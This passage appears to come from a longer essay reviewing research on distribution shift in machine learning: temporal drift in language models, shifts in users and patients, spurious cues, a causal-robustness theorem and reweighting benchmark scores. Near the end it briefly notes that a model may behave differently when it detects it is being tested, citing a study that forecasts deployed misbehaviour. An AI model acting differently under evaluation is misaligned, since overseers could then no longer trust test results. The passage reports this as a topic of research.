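*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that Fang and colleagues' experiments used models with low accuracy. The best model trained on the ImageNet captions classified only 31.5% of ImageNet's own test images correctly, so the finding may not apply fully to stronger models. Even CLIP's varied data only halved the loss.

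### Later text and newer facts

Thomas and colleagues tested how well language models trained on broad data handle changes in text over time. They trained small models, each on web text from a single year between 2013 and 2025. The models predicted text from nearby years best, and were worse at predicting text written after their training year than text written before it.

They also compared training on all the web text available up to a given year with training on only the last five years. The models trained on recent text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical papers better, so broader data does not always help. On scientific preprints, neither approach had a clear advantage. The older text may have taught the models an outdated mix of topics and styles that the context did not fully correct. Larger models might use the older text better.

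Later material is not always harder. Thomas and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both predicted scientific citations less accurately for more recent papers, but answered questions about news more accurately for more recent articles.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because a model may do well on old questions only by having seen the answers in training. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about scientific papers from a 26-month period. Accuracy did not fall for papers published after the models' training data ended when a language model wrote the questions, but it did fall when the models had to fill in words removed from the same papers. Rephrasing the questions in a programming benchmark also removed a decline that earlier tests had found. Accuracy may therefore fall on later questions because the models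 had less chance to memorise the answers, even if the relation between questions and answers has not changed.

Medical advice is a clearer case of the right answer changing. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared. The models often gave the outdated answer, and the proposed explanation is that older papers dominated their training data. If a model sees 90 papers that recommend a drug and ten later ones that warn against it, and gives each paper equal weight, it will favor the old advice by nine to one even though it has seen the correction.

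The problem is worse if the fact is missing altogether. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models can spot false references, using papers too recent for most of the models to have seen in full. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 59.5% of the genuine references to these papers, which is its false-positive rate. But the cutoff date of the training data doesn't fully explain such errors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had training data only a few months newer than that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, yet their false-positive rates changed by only about a tenth as much.

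### New users and patients

Many companies take a broadly trained model and train it further on their own users' requests. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, examined what happens when the users change. They fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on real requests from one period, user group or place. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each gave better responses than a copy of the same model fine-tuned on data matched to the test.

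The mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the test requests came from later months. It lost 87% and won 2% when they came from a different user group, and lost 88% and won 1% when they came from a different place. Its loss rate averaged 73% across the three cases, but this doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were.

The size of the shift does not explain these results well. Seegmiller and Preum scored the similarity of sets of requests from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same data scored 0.96. Requests from different user groups were slightly more similar (0.61) than requests from different months (0.54), yet the mismatched model lost about twice as often in the tests across user groups. In the tests over time, both models had trained on requests from the earlier months, which probably made them more alike. The experiment is good evidence that later, narrower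 training still matters after broad early training, but weak evidence about how much damage a given shift does.

*PHORECAST* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It trained a Llama model to predict how people respond to public health messages, then tested the model on groups missing from the training data. An answer counted as correct if it was within two points of the right one. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 72.9% for women aged 25 to 34, and from 50.7% to 76.6% for non-Christian men. The training data still contained other women, other young adults and other non-Christians, so it may have covered most of the relevant causes in other combinations.

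Models that handle both images and text can still lose much of their accuracy when the patients change. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested two such models on images of bowel tissue from two groups of patients, neither of which the models had trained on. It compared each model with a baseline that always names the most common tissue type. The models' leads over this baseline in the second group were only 63% and 58% as large as in the first. For example, if the baseline scored 20% in both groups, a model that scored 70% in the first and kept 60% of its lead would score 50% in the second. Differences in how laboratories prepared the tissue may have contributed to the drop, and so may a larger share of tissue types that are hard to identify.

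Even a change that should be irrelevant can change a model's answer. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked models whether an abnormality in an MRI scan was on the left, on the right or on both sides, then showed them the same images in reverse order. GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 22% of cases for one type of scan and 28% for another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10% and 13.5%.

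### Umbrellas in the sunshine

Broad data can also teach a model that two things usually go together. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a photograph of someone holding an umbrella on a sunny day. A model may say that it is raining, because people usually carry umbrellas in the rain.

Yang and colleagues started with 55,911 questions about images and examined the ones GPT-4o answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers identified errors that seemed to come from a misleading clue. The researchers then generated new images with and without each clue, and kept the 124 cases in which the clue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

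On the original 124 questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, and the best scored 37.9%. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means little, because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used to select the questions, scored 27.4%, compared with 78.8% on ordinary questions from the same sources. This suggests that different models share these weaknesses. The test cannot measure how common such errors are, and newer models may make fewer of them.

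Further training on generated images with misleading clues raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on misleading clues it had not trained on. This supports the idea that variety in training can prepare a model for new situations. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. The obvious clue was always misleading in the additional training data, whereas in ordinary photographs an umbrella is quite good evidence of rain. How much a model should rely on an umbrella as a sign of rain depends on how often people carry one in the sun, and so on the mix of causes.

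Language models can pick up misleading clues from grammar as well. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects and do worse when a familiar structure appears with a different subject. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because their training data could not be checked. It did not test models trained to reason step by step.

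### Must a robust model know the causes?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any system that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, not just useful correlations.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the conditions that determine its score. This is true of a weather forecast, but not of a price cut that changes sales. The best decision must also depend on how common the causes are, since otherwise an agent could ignore every shift. And the agent must do well under all mixtures of "local interventions", which set or alter a variable regardless of the others, such as infecting some patients at random. The interventions can apply to hidden causes too, and the theorem covers the easier case where the agent is told what has changed.

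The proof reconstructs the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a program has to guess whether a patient is ill, knows nothing about the individual, and scores one point for a correct guess. It should guess "ill" only if more than half of the patients are. An experimenter deliberately infects a random share r of the patients, tells the program what r is, and increases it until the guess changes. If a share p would have been ill anyway, the change comes when

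p + r(1 − p) = 0.5

If the program switches at r = 0.375, p must be 0.2. The experimenter then vaccinates everyone and repeats the procedure. If the switch now comes at r = 0.444, p has fallen to 0.1, so vaccination prevents half of the cases. The experimenter has thus inferred a causal effect from the program's guesses without asking about it directly. Richens and Everitt show how to use this method to identify every cause that matters, except in unusual cases where the particular probabilities happen to mask a cause's influence.

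If the agent is only approximately right, the causal model is too. Suppose the program's expected score can be up to 0.1 below the best possible. Before vaccination, it might then switch anywhere between r = 0.31 and r = 0.44, so the experimenter would know only that p was between about 0.11 and 0.27. After vaccination, p would be between 0 and about 0.18. The two ranges for p overlap, so she could no longer be sure that the vaccine worked.

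The theorem does not show that current models have learned a causal model. Nobody has shown that they are robust to all these changes, and the failures above suggest they are not. A model that is robust to a smaller set of changes may need only part of the causal structure. Richens and Everitt also warn that the training data may be insufficient for learning causes, even when there is an incentive to learn them. For example, nobody could tell from the second invented hospital's records whether a drug was helpful or harmful.

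Even a perfect causal model would not be enough for the official in Blank's town. Without a good clue to the new mix of households, the official would still have to guess it.

### Test scores and real use

Developers usually judge a new model by its score on a fixed set of test questions. This score is itself a regularity measured on one mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of programming questions and 50% of legal questions correctly. If 80% of the test is about programming and the rest is about law, the model scores 82%. At a law firm where 20% of questions are about programming and the rest are about law, it would be right 58% of the time. A second model that answers 75% of both kinds correctly would score lower on the test but be the better choice for the firm.

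*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) corrects for this by reweighting test results to match the mix of questions in use. This works only if the test includes every kind of question in use and the model's accuracy on each kind is the same in both settings. If the firm's legal questions are harder than those in the test, the reweighted score will still be too high. The household data in the Opower trials had the same weakness.

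Thomas and colleagues gave 19 open models questions from 12 dated collections and tried to predict each model's accuracy in the following year. Using only the latest year's result reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all the earlier years, and errors grew steadily as the results used for prediction got older. Taking dates into account also roughly halved how often someone would choose a model more than two percentage points worse than the best available.

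This strongly supports Robbins's advice to estimate again from recent data. With monthly results, using only the latest month reduced the error by about a fifth, and methods that also used the pattern of earlier months did even better. As with the drifting elasticity of herrings, a single recent measurement can be too noisy to use alone. These tests used collected questions, though, and real users might ask different ones.

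A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, and reweighting cannot correct for that. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tries to make the test resemble real use. It forecasts how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave and compares the forecasts with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made the forecasts without seeing the outcomes. This is a much more direct check than comparing one benchmark with another. But the conversations exclude business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool and other companies' software that uses the models, so even an accurate forecast might not apply to those uses.

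A hospital that adopts a model also needs to know which of the model's individual answers to trust. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compared seven methods of estimating this, using X-rays from institutions in two countries. The researchers always developed the estimates without data from the hospital where they would test them. The ranking of the simple methods changed from one setting to another, and choosing a method adaptively did no better than using a simple one throughout. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the method that worked best elsewhere will work best for its own patients.
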